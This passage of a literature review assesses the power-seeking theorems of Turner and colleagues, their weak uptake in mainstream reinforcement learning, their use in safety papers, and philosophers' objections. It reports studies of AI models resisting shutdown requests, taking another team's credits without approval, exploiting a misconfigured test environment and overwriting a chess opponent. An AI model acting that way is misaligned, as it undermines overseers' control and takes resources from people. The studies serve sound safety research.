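In the coin example, both terms on the right are one bit, so empowerment is zero. In a deterministic environment, the last term is zero, so the two measures are equal. They used entropic choice because they could estimate it by watching the leader, whereas estimating another agent's empowerment requires a simulator and a list of that agent's available actions.

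This paper uses a theorem only as motivation, and its algorithm and experiments would be the same without it. It also cites the preprint, so the later NeurIPS spotlight may not have influenced the citation.

### Empowerment researchers already had a measure

Empowerment research is the most obvious place to look for others. Since 2005, researchers in this field have studied agents that keep their options open, and one of its best-known papers, from 2008, is titled *Keep Your Options Open*.

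Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained agents whose only reward is empowerment. Each agent has a set of skills, which are different ways of behaving, each with a label. A state's empowerment is the most information, in bits, that a skill's label can give about where the agent will be later. If eight skills lead to eight clearly different places, the empowerment is three bits.

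The method trains two policies together. The first practises skills from a starting state. A classifier distinguishes these skills by their results, and how well it does so gives a lower bound on the starting state's empowerment. The second policy receives this bound as its reward and learns to move to states from which the agent can do many different things.

They tested the method in Craftax-Classic, a fast version of a survival game like Minecraft. Early in training, the agents learned to make and use tools, and to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

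Resource gathering and survival are standard examples of instrumental convergence. Ji and colleagues list both among the behaviours that theory had predicted, but credit the prediction to earlier work on empowerment. They don't mention POWER or the theorems when they discuss previous research or define their terms. This omission is understandable because their agents collect resources to become empowered, which is the goal they were given, whereas the theorems are about agents that seek power in pursuit of some other goal.

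The mathematics is much closer than the lack of citations suggests. Ji and colleagues describe an agent's future with the distribution

d(s′) = (1 − γ) × [P₁(s′) + γ P₂(s′) + γ² P₃(s′) + …]

where P₁(s′) is the probability of being in state s′ one step from now, P₂(s′) is the probability two steps from now, and so on. The same distribution is hidden in the definition of POWER. Subtracting the starting state from Turner and colleagues' visit distribution and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives exactly d. POWER is then the average, over reward functions, of the highest reward that any policy can earn when we weight the states by d. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that a choice of skill can carry about a state drawn from d.

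For an agent that can move in one step to any of several end states and must then stay there, the two measures are easy to compare. POWER assumes independent uniform rewards here:

| End states to choose from | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 3 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 6 |

POWER and empowerment rank the five situations in the same order. But each doubling of the options adds one bit of empowerment, while POWER barely increases once there are many options. POWER has to level off eventually even when rewards aren't uniform, because its definition requires rewards to stay within fixed limits. Empowerment is probably more convenient as a training reward in a large world.

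Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, argues that POWER suits MDPs better than empowerment does because POWER is based on optimal value. It objects to empowerment's arbitrary time horizon and suggests that considering whole policies instead of fixed sequences of actions might correct some of empowerment's odd results. Ji and colleagues use both policies and discounting, and trace the use of policies to a 2017 paper. Empowerment researchers had therefore addressed much of Turner's complaint without adopting POWER.

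They have also run into a version of Givoli's objection about the action log. Ji and colleagues warn that an agent can gain empowerment by controlling things that don't matter. In the survival game they therefore count only the agent's inventory, because counting health would reward an agent for being able to make itself ill. This is only a practical fix, since somebody still has to decide which variables matter, but the theorems offer less help with that decision.

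Other recent work on empowerment follows the same pattern. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) learns empowerment from recorded data and uses it to guide exploration. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) uses empowerment to prepare an agent before it is given a task. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) compares empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy as mathematical accounts of why an agent might act without an outside reward. POWER is not one of the three accounts, although the comparison would have been a natural place to discuss it.

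### Successor features, skills and symmetry

The visit distributions in the 2021 paper also have a long history in reinforcement learning. The successor representation, which dates from 1993, records how often a policy will visit each state, with later visits discounted. Successor features do the same for properties of states, such as whether there is food. If a new reward is a weighted sum of these features, multiplying the stored numbers by the new weights and adding the results gives the old policy's value under that reward, without learning everything again.

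*Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025), *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) and *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) all belong to this line of work. The last also draws on option discovery, where an "option" is a reusable behaviour lasting several steps, such as walking to a door. A partial check of these three papers and the four on empowerment and intrinsic motivation found no citation of either theorem paper. Some of the seven could still cite one in passing, but none seems to rely on the theorems.

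These researchers do consider many reward functions at once, but they want to know how an agent can prepare for a reward revealed later. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) studied agents that learn a set of skills before they receive any reward. They proved that, with a common type of method, the skills don't include an optimal one for every reward function. They also proved that, under an assumption about how the agent adapts later, the average over the skills is the best starting point if an adversary picks the reward. That guarantee covers the worst case, whereas a theorem about most reward functions doesn't help if the reward turns out to be one of the exceptions.

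Symmetry is another shared topic. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) studies MDP homomorphisms, which map a complicated environment onto a simpler one while preserving the value of every policy that matters. For example, if a robot's task looks the same in a mirror, the robot can reuse on the right what it learns on the left. The paper proves that learning in the simplified environment is equivalent to learning in the original, and uses this result to develop a family of algorithms that beats strong existing methods on visual control problems.

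A homomorphism has to match rewards as well as movements, because its purpose is to make one particular task easier. Turner and colleagues match only the movements, then swap the rewards to see how often the best action changes. Researchers in either field therefore couldn't simply reuse the other's theorems, but they may have missed an opportunity. Turner and colleagues hoped for results about sets of options that are almost but not exactly copies, and the homomorphism algorithms use a measure of how nearly two parts of an environment behave alike. A measure of this kind seems like a sensible place to start.

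Turner and colleagues tried to connect their work to this field. They cite research showing that value functions contain information about the structure of the environment, and they say that a 2002 method for finding bottleneck states, such as doorways, identifies states that are useful for many goals. Apart from Franzmeyer and colleagues, there is little sign that researchers in the field took an interest in their work.

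### The results "of independent interest"

An appendix to the 2021 paper lists contributions to MDP theory that its authors thought would be useful outside the debate about power. The main text also contains some general results. It calls a visit distribution non-dominated if some reward function, at some discount rate, makes it strictly better than all the others. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two neighbouring states, alternating between them is never strictly best, so a search for optimal behaviour can ignore that option.

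By Proposition 5.5, if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, that limit is 0.01. So a patient agent's POWER can change a lot in a single step only if the agent can't immediately and reliably undo the move.

These are general facts about MDPs, and somebody could use them without caring about AI risk. The only reuse found is in the follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, which generalises some of the earlier lemmas in an appendix. Citations may miss some use, because people often prove a small lemma again instead of looking for it, but there is no sign that these results became standard tools in the field.

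### Recommendations at DeepMind

Citations don't capture informal recommendations between colleagues. In a comment on Turner's 2022 retrospective on his doctorate, Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote that she had often referred researchers there, especially those working on reinforcement learning, to the power-seeking paper to explain instrumental convergence. She called a formal NeurIPS paper "a much better reference for that audience" than Omohundro's essay.

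Krakovna was describing her own actions, so there is little reason to doubt that she made these recommendations. Her account is good evidence that the paper reached some mainstream researchers who never cited it. It also suggests that conference acceptance mattered, since Omohundro's essay already contained the basic argument.

Krakovna doesn't say in her comment how the recipients reacted, and she doesn't mention anyone who changed their mind or their research. She was also sympathetic to the work. She thought it useful for convincing machine-learning researchers that alignment is hard, and the following year she published a paper that builds on the follow-up. One of Franzmeyer's coauthors, Mateusz Malinowski, was also at DeepMind, but there is no evidence that Krakovna's recommendations influenced that citation.

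This was also the kind of outreach that Givoli had warned against. Reinforcement learning researchers are better able than most people to notice the assumptions about optimality and finite states, but they won't notice them if they read only the abstract.

### Why mainstream researchers rarely cite the theorems

The reasons can only be guessed at, but judging by neighbouring papers, the most important is probably that the theorems don't provide an algorithm. Work on symmetry gave researchers a faster way to learn, and work on empowerment gave them a reward they could train on. The theorems describe optimal behaviour but don't help produce it. Even Franzmeyer and colleagues, who liked the theory, had to design their own measure before they could train anything.

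Calculating POWER also takes a lot of computation. The obvious method is to draw a large number of reward functions, find an optimal policy for each, and average the results. With 1,000 reward functions, that means solving the environment 1,000 times, which is easy for a fork with three end states but not when each solution is a full training run. *The Veto Variable* mentions a tool called POWERplay that measures power-seeking incentives in reinforcement learning environments, but it describes the environments where this is currently possible as gridworld-scale. No one seems to have tried calculating POWER with a single representation that works for all rewards, which in principle would take much less computation because it would supply an approximately optimal policy for each new reward function without further training.

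"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" also offers no benchmark. Papers on new learning methods usually compare scores on shared tasks and have to cite the methods they compare against, but they don't have to compare a new method with a theorem such as Theorem 6.13.

The restriction to finite MDPs seems less important than it first appears, since plenty of respected reinforcement learning theory also assumes finitely many states. According to Ji and colleagues, most earlier work on empowerment had the same restriction, yet researchers kept developing it for two decades. Unlike the power-seeking theorems, empowerment came with a quantity to maximise, so each improvement in computing or approximation gave researchers a reason to return to it. It was also introduced 14 years before the first version of the power-seeking paper.

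The 2021 paper's motive may have put some people off. The paper opens with the worry that intelligent agents could gain power over humans, and it doesn't explain how to train a better agent. But an unfamiliar motive can't be the whole explanation, because Franzmeyer and colleagues found a constructive use for the same result. They start from the instrumental convergence thesis, citing Bostrom, Omohundro and Russell, so they already knew the literature the theorems came from. A researcher who came to the problem through empowerment or successor features would have had much less reason to look there.

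## How do safety papers use the theorems?

Safety researchers have used the theorems as support for claims about risk, as a starting point for new theory, and as background to experiments on language models. The theorems' technical conditions matter most for claims about risk, because a reader may take a theorem as proof of something it doesn't cover. They matter less for experiments, whose results don't depend on whether the cited theory applies.

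### Supporting a claim about risk

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become dangerous if developers train it as they train today's best models. It could learn to deceive its supervisors for reward, acquire goals that conflict with human interests, and seek power to achieve them. Richard Ngo, the lead author, told Turner that studying optimal policies was a mistake.

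Ngo and colleagues cite the theorems to support the claim that many goals give an agent reason to seek power. They first present Bostrom's thesis to that effect and Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot. They then credit Turner and colleagues with formalizing the thesis, writing that "optimal policies for random reward functions statistically tend to move to high-power states".

This keeps the word "optimal", which is probably the most important condition. "Random" is a fair substitute for "most" if every state's reward is independent and identically distributed, since counting and drawing at random then give the same answer. But the sentence doesn't mention that the environment has to be finite and contain the right symmetries. In a March 2025 revision, Ngo and colleagues add in brackets that the result holds in a wide class of environments. That is better but still doesn't specify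 the class, which was Givoli's complaint about the 2021 paper.

The summary "move to high-power states" is a bigger problem because it is false in general, though the title of the 2021 paper suggests roughly the same thing. It is true at forks that lead to separate destinations. But the broadest theorem is about where an agent ends up, and in Givoli's example, a car on a one-way street loses POWER with each move that most reward functions favour.

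I think the argument depends little on its citation of the theorems, because Ngo and colleagues don't expect trained systems to have random goals.

Ngo and colleagues expect training to produce goals that were consistently correlated with reward, such as convincing human supervisors or acquiring resources. The theorems' count over every rearrangement of a reward function doesn't apply directly to goals selected this way. Ngo and colleagues also limit their argument to goals with a broad scope, since a robot that only wants to fetch coffee needs to survive only until it has the coffee. The theorems about average-optimal agents assume unlimited patience, so they can't help show that training produces goals with a broad scope.

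Ngo and colleagues also support the passage with a study in which language models fine-tuned to maximise their score in text-based games took the most power-seeking actions. In the 2025 revision, they add that OpenAI's o1 model exploited a misconfigured test environment to complete a task in an unintended way, and they cite a study in which reasoning models playing against chess engines sometimes modified or overwrote their opponent.

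A sympathetic online review, *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, objects that an agent pursues instrumental goals only as far as its final goals require. Someone who wants to be a good father, for example, needs some money but has no insatiable desire for it. The objection also applies to the theorems, which compare options without measuring how much power an agent would want. They give a reward function that slightly favours staying switched on the same weight as one that favours conquering the world.

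*The Veto Variable* handles the 2021 result more carefully. It quotes the symmetry condition, notes that "most" doesn't mean all, and leaves open whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable. It summarizes the follow-up more loosely, describing retargetable decision-makers as ones whose objective can vary across a family of goals and saying that they tend to move to states with more options. Theorem 3.6 includes neither the objective nor the link to having more options.

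### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar try to extend the theorems to trained agents. They accept that an agent may not learn to optimise its training reward, and that training doesn't pick goals at random from all possible reward functions. They ask whether the counting argument still works when limited to goals that fit what the agent did in training.

They call these goals the training-compatible goal set. A reward function belongs to the set if, in every state the agent visited during training, the trained agent's action is the best one according to that function. The earlier example of coins at the end of a corridor has a real counterpart in CoinRun, a simple platform game where the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Getting the coin and reaching the end of the level are therefore both in the set. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent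 ignored it and went to the end of the level.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine the agent in a new situation, where one action leads to shutdown and the others lead elsewhere. The agent has never visited any of the states it can reach from there, including shutdown. Swapping the rewards of these unseen states doesn't change the rewards the agent received in training, so they argue that the goal with swapped rewards still fits the training. This lets them use the swapping argument from the follow-up.

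In their model, shutdown pays its reward once, and then nothing more happens. Compare this with another state that the agent can keep revisiting. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to that state, where a visit at the next step counts as 1, a visit one step later as γ, and so on. If no reward is negative, then

value of shutting down = γ × r(shutdown)

value of revisiting the other state ≥ γ × V × r(other state)

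V is greater than 1 when γ is high enough, so if shutting down is optimal, its single reward must be higher than the other state's reward. Swapping the two rewards gives the other state the higher reward, which the agent receives more than once on average, so avoiding shutdown is then better. With n such states there are n swaps, and Theorem 3.6 shows that at least n times as many training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutting down.

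Krakovna and Kramar turn this count into a probability by assuming that training is equally likely to produce any goal in the set. If the agent has nine states to revisit, it then avoids shutdown with a probability of at least 90%, ignoring ties.

The rule that shutdown pays only once has a large effect. In the 2021 paper, a terminal state keeps paying for ever. Suppose the new situation offers shutdown or either of two rooms, where the agent can stay for good. Three rewards can be assigned to these three states in six ways:

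| Rewards to assign | γ | Assignments that favour shutdown | Assignments that favour a room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 6 |
| −1, −4, −6 | 0.9 | 6 | 0 |

For positive rewards, the theorem guarantees a majority of at least two to one, and the majority is exactly two to one at γ = 0.4. At γ = 0.9, a room's reward counts ten times, and no assignment favours shutdown. The last row subtracts 7 from each reward, so the agent loses reward at every step it stays in a room and always prefers to shut down. In the 2021 model, the same subtraction would change nothing, because the agent would keep losing reward after shutdown too.

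Krakovna and Kramar exclude the last row by assuming that no reward is negative. They list this among their simplifying assumptions, but it is a substantial one, because designers commonly give an agent a small penalty for each step to make it finish quickly. The proof also fails if an agent is indifferent to shutdown and breaks the tie in favour of it. An agent that cares only about things it encountered in training would be indifferent in this way, because it would give every unseen state a reward of zero.

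The swaps also need a condition that isn't listed. Suppose the agent could have entered a state during training but never did. If a swap gives that state a very high reward, the agent's behaviour in training is no longer optimal, so the new goal no longer fits the training. CoinRun avoids this problem because the altered levels are separate from the training levels.

The uniform draw is the hardest assumption to accept. It means that nothing an agent learns about obeying a stop button in one building carries over to a building it has never seen. Real networks do generalise. Ngo and colleagues mention a language model that was trained to follow instructions in English and also followed them in French. Generalisation could make shutdown more or less likely than the uniform draw suggests, depending on what the agent has learned.

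Krakovna and Kramar's proof assumes that the agent pursues its learned goal optimally, so the result covers learned goals but not the imperfect policies that training usually produces. Ngo and colleagues cite it as extending the theory to "agents that learn internally-represented goals". That description is correct but omits the assumption that the goal is drawn at random, without which the proof gives no probability. *The Veto Variable* omits this assumption too, although Krakovna and Kramar state it in both their introduction and their conclusion.

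### Adding a second agent

The 2021 paper left open whether an agent that seeks POWER takes power from others. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, and his collaborators studied this in *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, a 2022 series of posts. They asked whether AIs that learn faster than people would compete with people by default.

The experiments are numerical calculations. For the single-agent case, Harris estimated POWER by sampling reward functions with independent, uniformly distributed rewards. He solved each one by value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly updates the value of every state until the values settle.

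In a maze where the agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put, a short-sighted agent with γ = 0.01 has the most POWER at junctions and the least at dead ends. For an agent that counts only the next step, POWER rises with the number of choices, from 2/3 at a dead end (two choices) to 3/4 in a corridor (three) and 4/5 at a three-way junction (four). At γ = 0.99, POWER is highest in a few cells near the centre of the whole maze. Harris found the same pattern on an irregular grid of 220 cells, comparing γ = 0.1 with γ = 0.99.

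Harris says POWER becomes more concentrated as the agent looks further ahead, and suggests that far-sighted agents might compete for the few best positions. But the colours in each map run from that map's lowest value to its highest, which can make small differences look large. Proposition 5.5 of the 2021 paper implies that POWER at the centre and at a corner of a 3 × 3 grid, which are two steps apart, can differ by at most 0.02 at γ = 0.99, so a patient agent loses little by standing somewhere other than the best position.

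The multi-agent experiments put Agent H, which represents a human, on the same grid as Agent A, the dominant learner, which represents a powerful AI. On a 3 × 3 grid, states that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less, even when their final goals were independent. A later post, also by Harris, moved the agents to a larger grid with a more complicated layout. Forbidding them to occupy the same cell made this conflict stronger.

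A smaller example, which isn't from the posts, shows why. A human and an AI each want to settle in one of two cells, and their rewards for the cells are all independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If they can share a cell, both take their favourite and average 2/3. If they can't share and the AI chooses first, the AI still averages 2/3, but the human gets the remaining cell and averages 1/2. The human does worse even though the AI's goal is unrelated to the human's.

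These experiments are a useful addition to the theory, because a proof about one agent can't show competition between agents. Harris called the results direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis, at least in the settings studied. That claim is slightly too strong, because the agents were optimal, had random goals and acted on small grids. Harris's team also agreed with a commenter that the set-up is a better model of the limiting case, where the AI has a very large advantage, than of the transition to it.

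Another commenter questioned whether having more options still means having more power when somebody else can respond. Suppose a buyer and a seller would both accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000 for a car. If the buyer makes a binding public promise to pay no more than $5,000, the seller's best reply is to accept $5,000. The buyer gains by giving up options, whereas in the single-agent theory removing options can never raise POWER.

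### Background to experiments on language models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cites both theorem papers, work by Krakovna and Kramar, and five other works for the statement that agents may resist shutdown. The word "may" makes this statement defensible. The paper later summarises the same literature as showing that avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any goal. This is stronger than the 2021 guarantee, which allows half the goals in an orbit to favour shutdown.

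Their method takes a recording of an agent partway through a task, inserts a request to stop, and asks a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request comes from its trusted operator. They tested seven models on 150 tasks and recorded sessions, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for 63,000 tests.

Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of software repairs, and in 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which consists of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, and hid requests to stop in data files, where stopping is the mistake. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were:

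| Model | Non-compliance with signature check | Non-compliance without it | Stops on hidden requests (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests it couldn't verify and none of those it could. It also ignored almost all the hidden requests. This looks more like caution about who is giving the order than a wish to stay on. On Terminal-Bench 2, the reason models most often gave for not complying was that the request seemed suspicious (38.6% of cases). In another 22.0%, the reason was that the task came first.

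The experiment's design does not appear to use the theorems. They concern how many different goals favour avoiding shutdown, but every model here had the same kind of goal, to finish some software work. The experiment needs only Russell's argument that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

One result bears on instrumental reasoning. If models resist shutdown in order to finish a task, cancelling the task should remove their reason to resist. Requests that announced a cancellation did have the lowest non-compliance rate in all three datasets. But without the signature check, requests from a human overseer had the lowest rate, so the pattern isn't robust.

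Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals given in the prompt, not goals a model might have acquired in training. They also did not test whether a model would prevent the request from being sent, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send it would get a perfect score.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) studies when AI agents break instructions because doing so is useful. It cites the 2021 paper and Krakovna and Kramar, among others, as a theoretical basis for treating that question as well defined. This is a modest and mostly fair use of the theory, although the paper doesn't calculate POWER and instead specifies which shortcut counts for each task.

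The paper tests ten models on seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the agent has to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team without approval. Each model ran eight versions of each task, three times each. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86.

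In the basic version, the rules forbid a shortcut that would help, and models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the official route was blocked, they took it in 37 of 210. In the blocked version of the budget task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Telling the models that success was critical did not change the overall rate.

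The most relevant comparison for instrumental convergence is between two versions where the rules allowed the shortcut. Models took the shortcut in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task and in about 0.5% when it didn't. So the shortcut's usefulness seems to matter, which Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted without any theorems.

A test of the theorems would keep the office the same and vary the agent's goal, for example by swapping the values of the possible outcomes. It would then count how many goals lead the agent to take more resources or avoid shutdown. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied the circumstances instead. They say that their results don't by themselves confirm the instrumental convergence thesis, and that usefulness for one task doesn't show convergence across different final goals.

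### An informal argument under review

Ngo and colleagues made their case without theorems of their own, and their paper may have been harder to get through review. According to *Alignment, Goals, and The Gut-Head Gap*, reviewers liked an earlier submission, but the chair rejected it as "too speculative". The same text appears on the Effective Altruism Forum and on its author's site, so this is one source. It doesn't name the conference or explain how its author knew about the decision.

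ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for 2024. This is consistent with an earlier rejection but doesn't confirm the reason for it. In the accepted abstract, Ngo and colleagues call it a position paper and describe the AGI systems as hypothetical. These descriptions may have made the speculation easier to accept, but there is no evidence that Ngo and colleagues added them in response to the chair.

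Theorems may have made the same worry respectable to reviewers. Ngo and colleagues gave them no proofs to judge. Turner and colleagues also speculated beyond their proofs, but reviewers could judge the proofs even if they doubted the speculation, and the paper received a spotlight.

But we can't isolate the effect of the theorems by comparing two papers that also differed in other ways, including the committees, the years and the quality of the writing. The 2021 paper had apparently failed at an earlier attempt too, so both papers may have needed more than one try. By 2024, far more people had used capable language models, which probably made the subject seem less speculative. The ICLR acceptance does show that a safety argument could get into a leading conference without a theorem.

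## What do philosophers say the theorems fail to show?

Most papers that cite the theorems give them a sentence or two, but a few philosophers have worked through the definitions and asked how much of the case for AI risk the theorems can support. They object to what people infer from the proofs, especially the inference that an agent will take power from us because power would be useful to it. None claims to have found a mistake in the proofs themselves.

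### Useful is not the same as pursued

Thorstad starts from a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The first two steps are that by 2070, people will be able to build powerful AI agents at a reasonable cost and will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some misaligned agents will seek power over humans, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all control, and that the loss will be an existential catastrophe. Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth steps. If power helps with nearly any goal, designers will struggle to find a useful goal for which power is worthless, and misaligned agents will want power.

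Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, points out that Bostrom's statement of the thesis contains two claims. The first is that power, resources and so on would be useful to a superintelligent agent if it had them. The second is that such an agent will probably find it rational to pursue them. A billion dollars would help Gallow with many goals, but Gallow isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the money isn't worth the time and the risk of failure. The argument for catastrophe depends on the second claim, because only that one predicts what the agent will do.

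One reply is that a superintelligence could gain power with much less effort. Gallow answers that a cost, such as effort, is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes low costs is already assuming something about the agent's desires.

Thorstad draws the same distinction and also describes a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which holds that agents with many different goals are likely to pursue something, such as power, so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

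The 2021 paper's comparisons of POWER concern how useful it is to be in a state, while its theorems about optimal actions concern pursuit. Optimality already takes into account the benefits of reaching a state and any drawbacks included in the reward function. Turner's teleporter upgrade, which adds power but usually isn't worth the extra step, illustrates the same point as Gallow's billion dollars. So Turner and colleagues don't simply confuse usefulness with pursuit, but their theorems fall well short of establishing Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since they don't measure how much power an agent would want or at whose expense.

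Even the claim about usefulness depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of this, and examines accounts based on probability and on fit. POWER has its own account, in which a position promotes a goal more when the best policy from there earns more reward.

### Thorstad's five challenges

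Thorstad restates Proposition 6.9, the result about keeping options open, and sets aside the average-reward results as unnecessary for the argument. The restatement contains two small errors, but none of the five challenges depends on them. It defines a 1-cycle the way the 2021 paper defines a terminal state. Its formula for "most" uses a strict inequality, which would make the theorem false because ties are possible, though the accompanying words, "at least as many", are correct.

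**Premise shifting.** The theorems are about options and shutdown, while Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about disempowering humanity. Thorstad thinks the 2021 paper most naturally supports a conditional claim, that an AI whose goals would disempower humanity will probably resist being switched off. That would be a reply to someone who says we could just switch off a hostile AI, but it assumes that the AI is hostile.

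Thorstad borrows three senses of human disempowerment from the philosopher Adam Bales: AI could hold illegitimate power over people, stop them from building flourishing lives, or take away their influence over the course of civilisation. POWER measures none of these. Corollary 6.14 covers harmless reward functions as well as harmful ones, and an agent that wants to be in a better position to save whales also counts as seeking POWER. Turner and colleagues present the step from seeking POWER to accumulating resources at others' expense only as a conjecture. The 2022 follow-up doesn't fill this gap, because its central theorem doesn't measure power at all.

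**The wise fool problem.** According to Thorstad, the theorems use a model too simple even for human thought to describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity. This seems to me the weakest challenge. An MDP describes an environment and a goal but doesn't limit how the agent reasons. Finding an optimal policy may take any amount of sophistication, and an agent that evaluated its options in a different way would still make the same choices if it wanted the same total reward.

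Thorstad's better point is that reward depends only on the current state, which limits what such an agent can prefer. If shutdown is a single state, the agent can't prefer a shutdown its operators requested to one that a thief caused. The modeller could use separate states for these, but that would change the count. Much of this challenge doesn't apply to the follow-up, because its central theorem covers any suitable decision procedure, whether or not it involves reinforcement learning. Thorstad mainly discusses the follow-up's remarks about trained agents, which Turner and Tadepalli had already labelled as speculation.

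**Designer neutrality.** The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent, but we want to know what will happen given those people's choices. Thorstad considers two ways to interpret "most". On the first, the probabilities over reward functions are the agent's own beliefs. The agent then maximises expected reward according to those beliefs, and rearranging them makes no difference to what it does. But Turner and colleagues describe the probabilities as our beliefs about the agent, so this interpretation doesn't fit their set-up. On the second interpretation, designers or environments could easily have been different enough to produce the rearranged rewards, and Thorstad wants an argument for that.

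On a more modest interpretation, the count gives a probability for someone who has no idea which state has which reward, because that person has reason to treat all the rearrangements as equally likely. But nobody who has designed and trained a system is that ignorant. The same objection applies to the follow-up, because designers often choose its parameter.

Thorstad raises a similar complaint about an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent strips resources from regions of the universe it cares little about. He argues that the agent's designers could make it care a lot about the region where people live.

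**Threat durability.** A danger isn't much of an existential risk if an easy fix removes it. Thorstad's example of such a fix is Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in any other room. By Proposition 6.9, at least as many reward functions then favour entering Dreamland as favour entering any one of those rooms.

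The example meets the theorem's conditions, and the effect can be large. Suppose going right at the fork leads to end states B and C, and going left leads to 18 dream states, in each of which the agent can stay. If rewards are independent and come from the same continuous distribution, the best of the 20 states is in Dreamland with probability 18/20, so an average-optimal agent goes there 90% of the time. The follow-up strengthens Thorstad's case here because it guarantees that at least nine times as many reward functions favour Dreamland as favour B or C.

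A defender of the theorems could accept this result, but then we could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland. The defender could instead say that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally and treat Dreamland much like being switched off. That is more plausible, but it depends on a claim about what agents value, which the count was meant to make unnecessary. Turner's reply about Givoli's action log relied on a similar claim.

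**Amorality.** Thorstad's last challenge is that the agents in the models lack moral understanding or motivation. The theorems don't assume this. A reward function can rank outcomes exactly as morality does, and the theorems apply to its orbit like any other. But most rearrangements of it will rank some immoral outcome highest, and the theorems give no reason to expect one of those instead of the original. This challenge, like designer neutrality, arises because the count gives every rearrangement equal weight. The follow-up counts in the same way, though it mentions agents that share human interests as an exception to the concerns it raises.

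### What the 2026 paper changes

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) keeps the challenges of premise shifting and threat durability, drops the wise fool problem, and replaces the other two challenges with the "motivational inertness of involution". An involution is a rearrangement that swaps some pairs of states and leaves the others in place.

The example comes from an eight-state environment in the 2021 paper, where the agent can shut down, enter a left room or enter a right room. One agent values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, two in the right room at 1 each, and the remaining three at 0, so it shuts down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s makes the agent enter the right room instead.

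Thorstad accepts that most rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown, and a full count confirms this. For an agent that maximises long-run average reward, 1,210 of the 1,680 distinct arrangements of these values favour avoiding shutdown, 321 favour shutdown and 149 are ties.

But the agent acts on the values it has. The other arrangements matter only if slightly different training could easily have given it one that makes it resist shutdown. Thorstad doubts this for any agent with a reasonable capacity to learn values, and draws a comparison with choosing how to treat an old lady. Thorstad values helping her across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four actions, 18 rank a crime highest. That doesn't make Thorstad lucky not to be a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't either.

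This is better than the complaint about designer neutrality because it identifies what is missing, a model of how training selects goals. But Thorstad doesn't provide one either. Thorstad asserts that even with imperfect moral learning, a superintelligent agent would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That is also a claim about training, and the theorems can't confirm or refute it.

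Krakovna and Kramar had tried to restrict the count to goals that fit an agent's training, but Thorstad cites them only briefly and expects the objections to carry over. The one about inertness does apply to their last step, which assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the remaining goals. (The same list of follow-up theorems includes, apparently by mistake, a 2020 handbook chapter on brain enhancement by a different Turner.)

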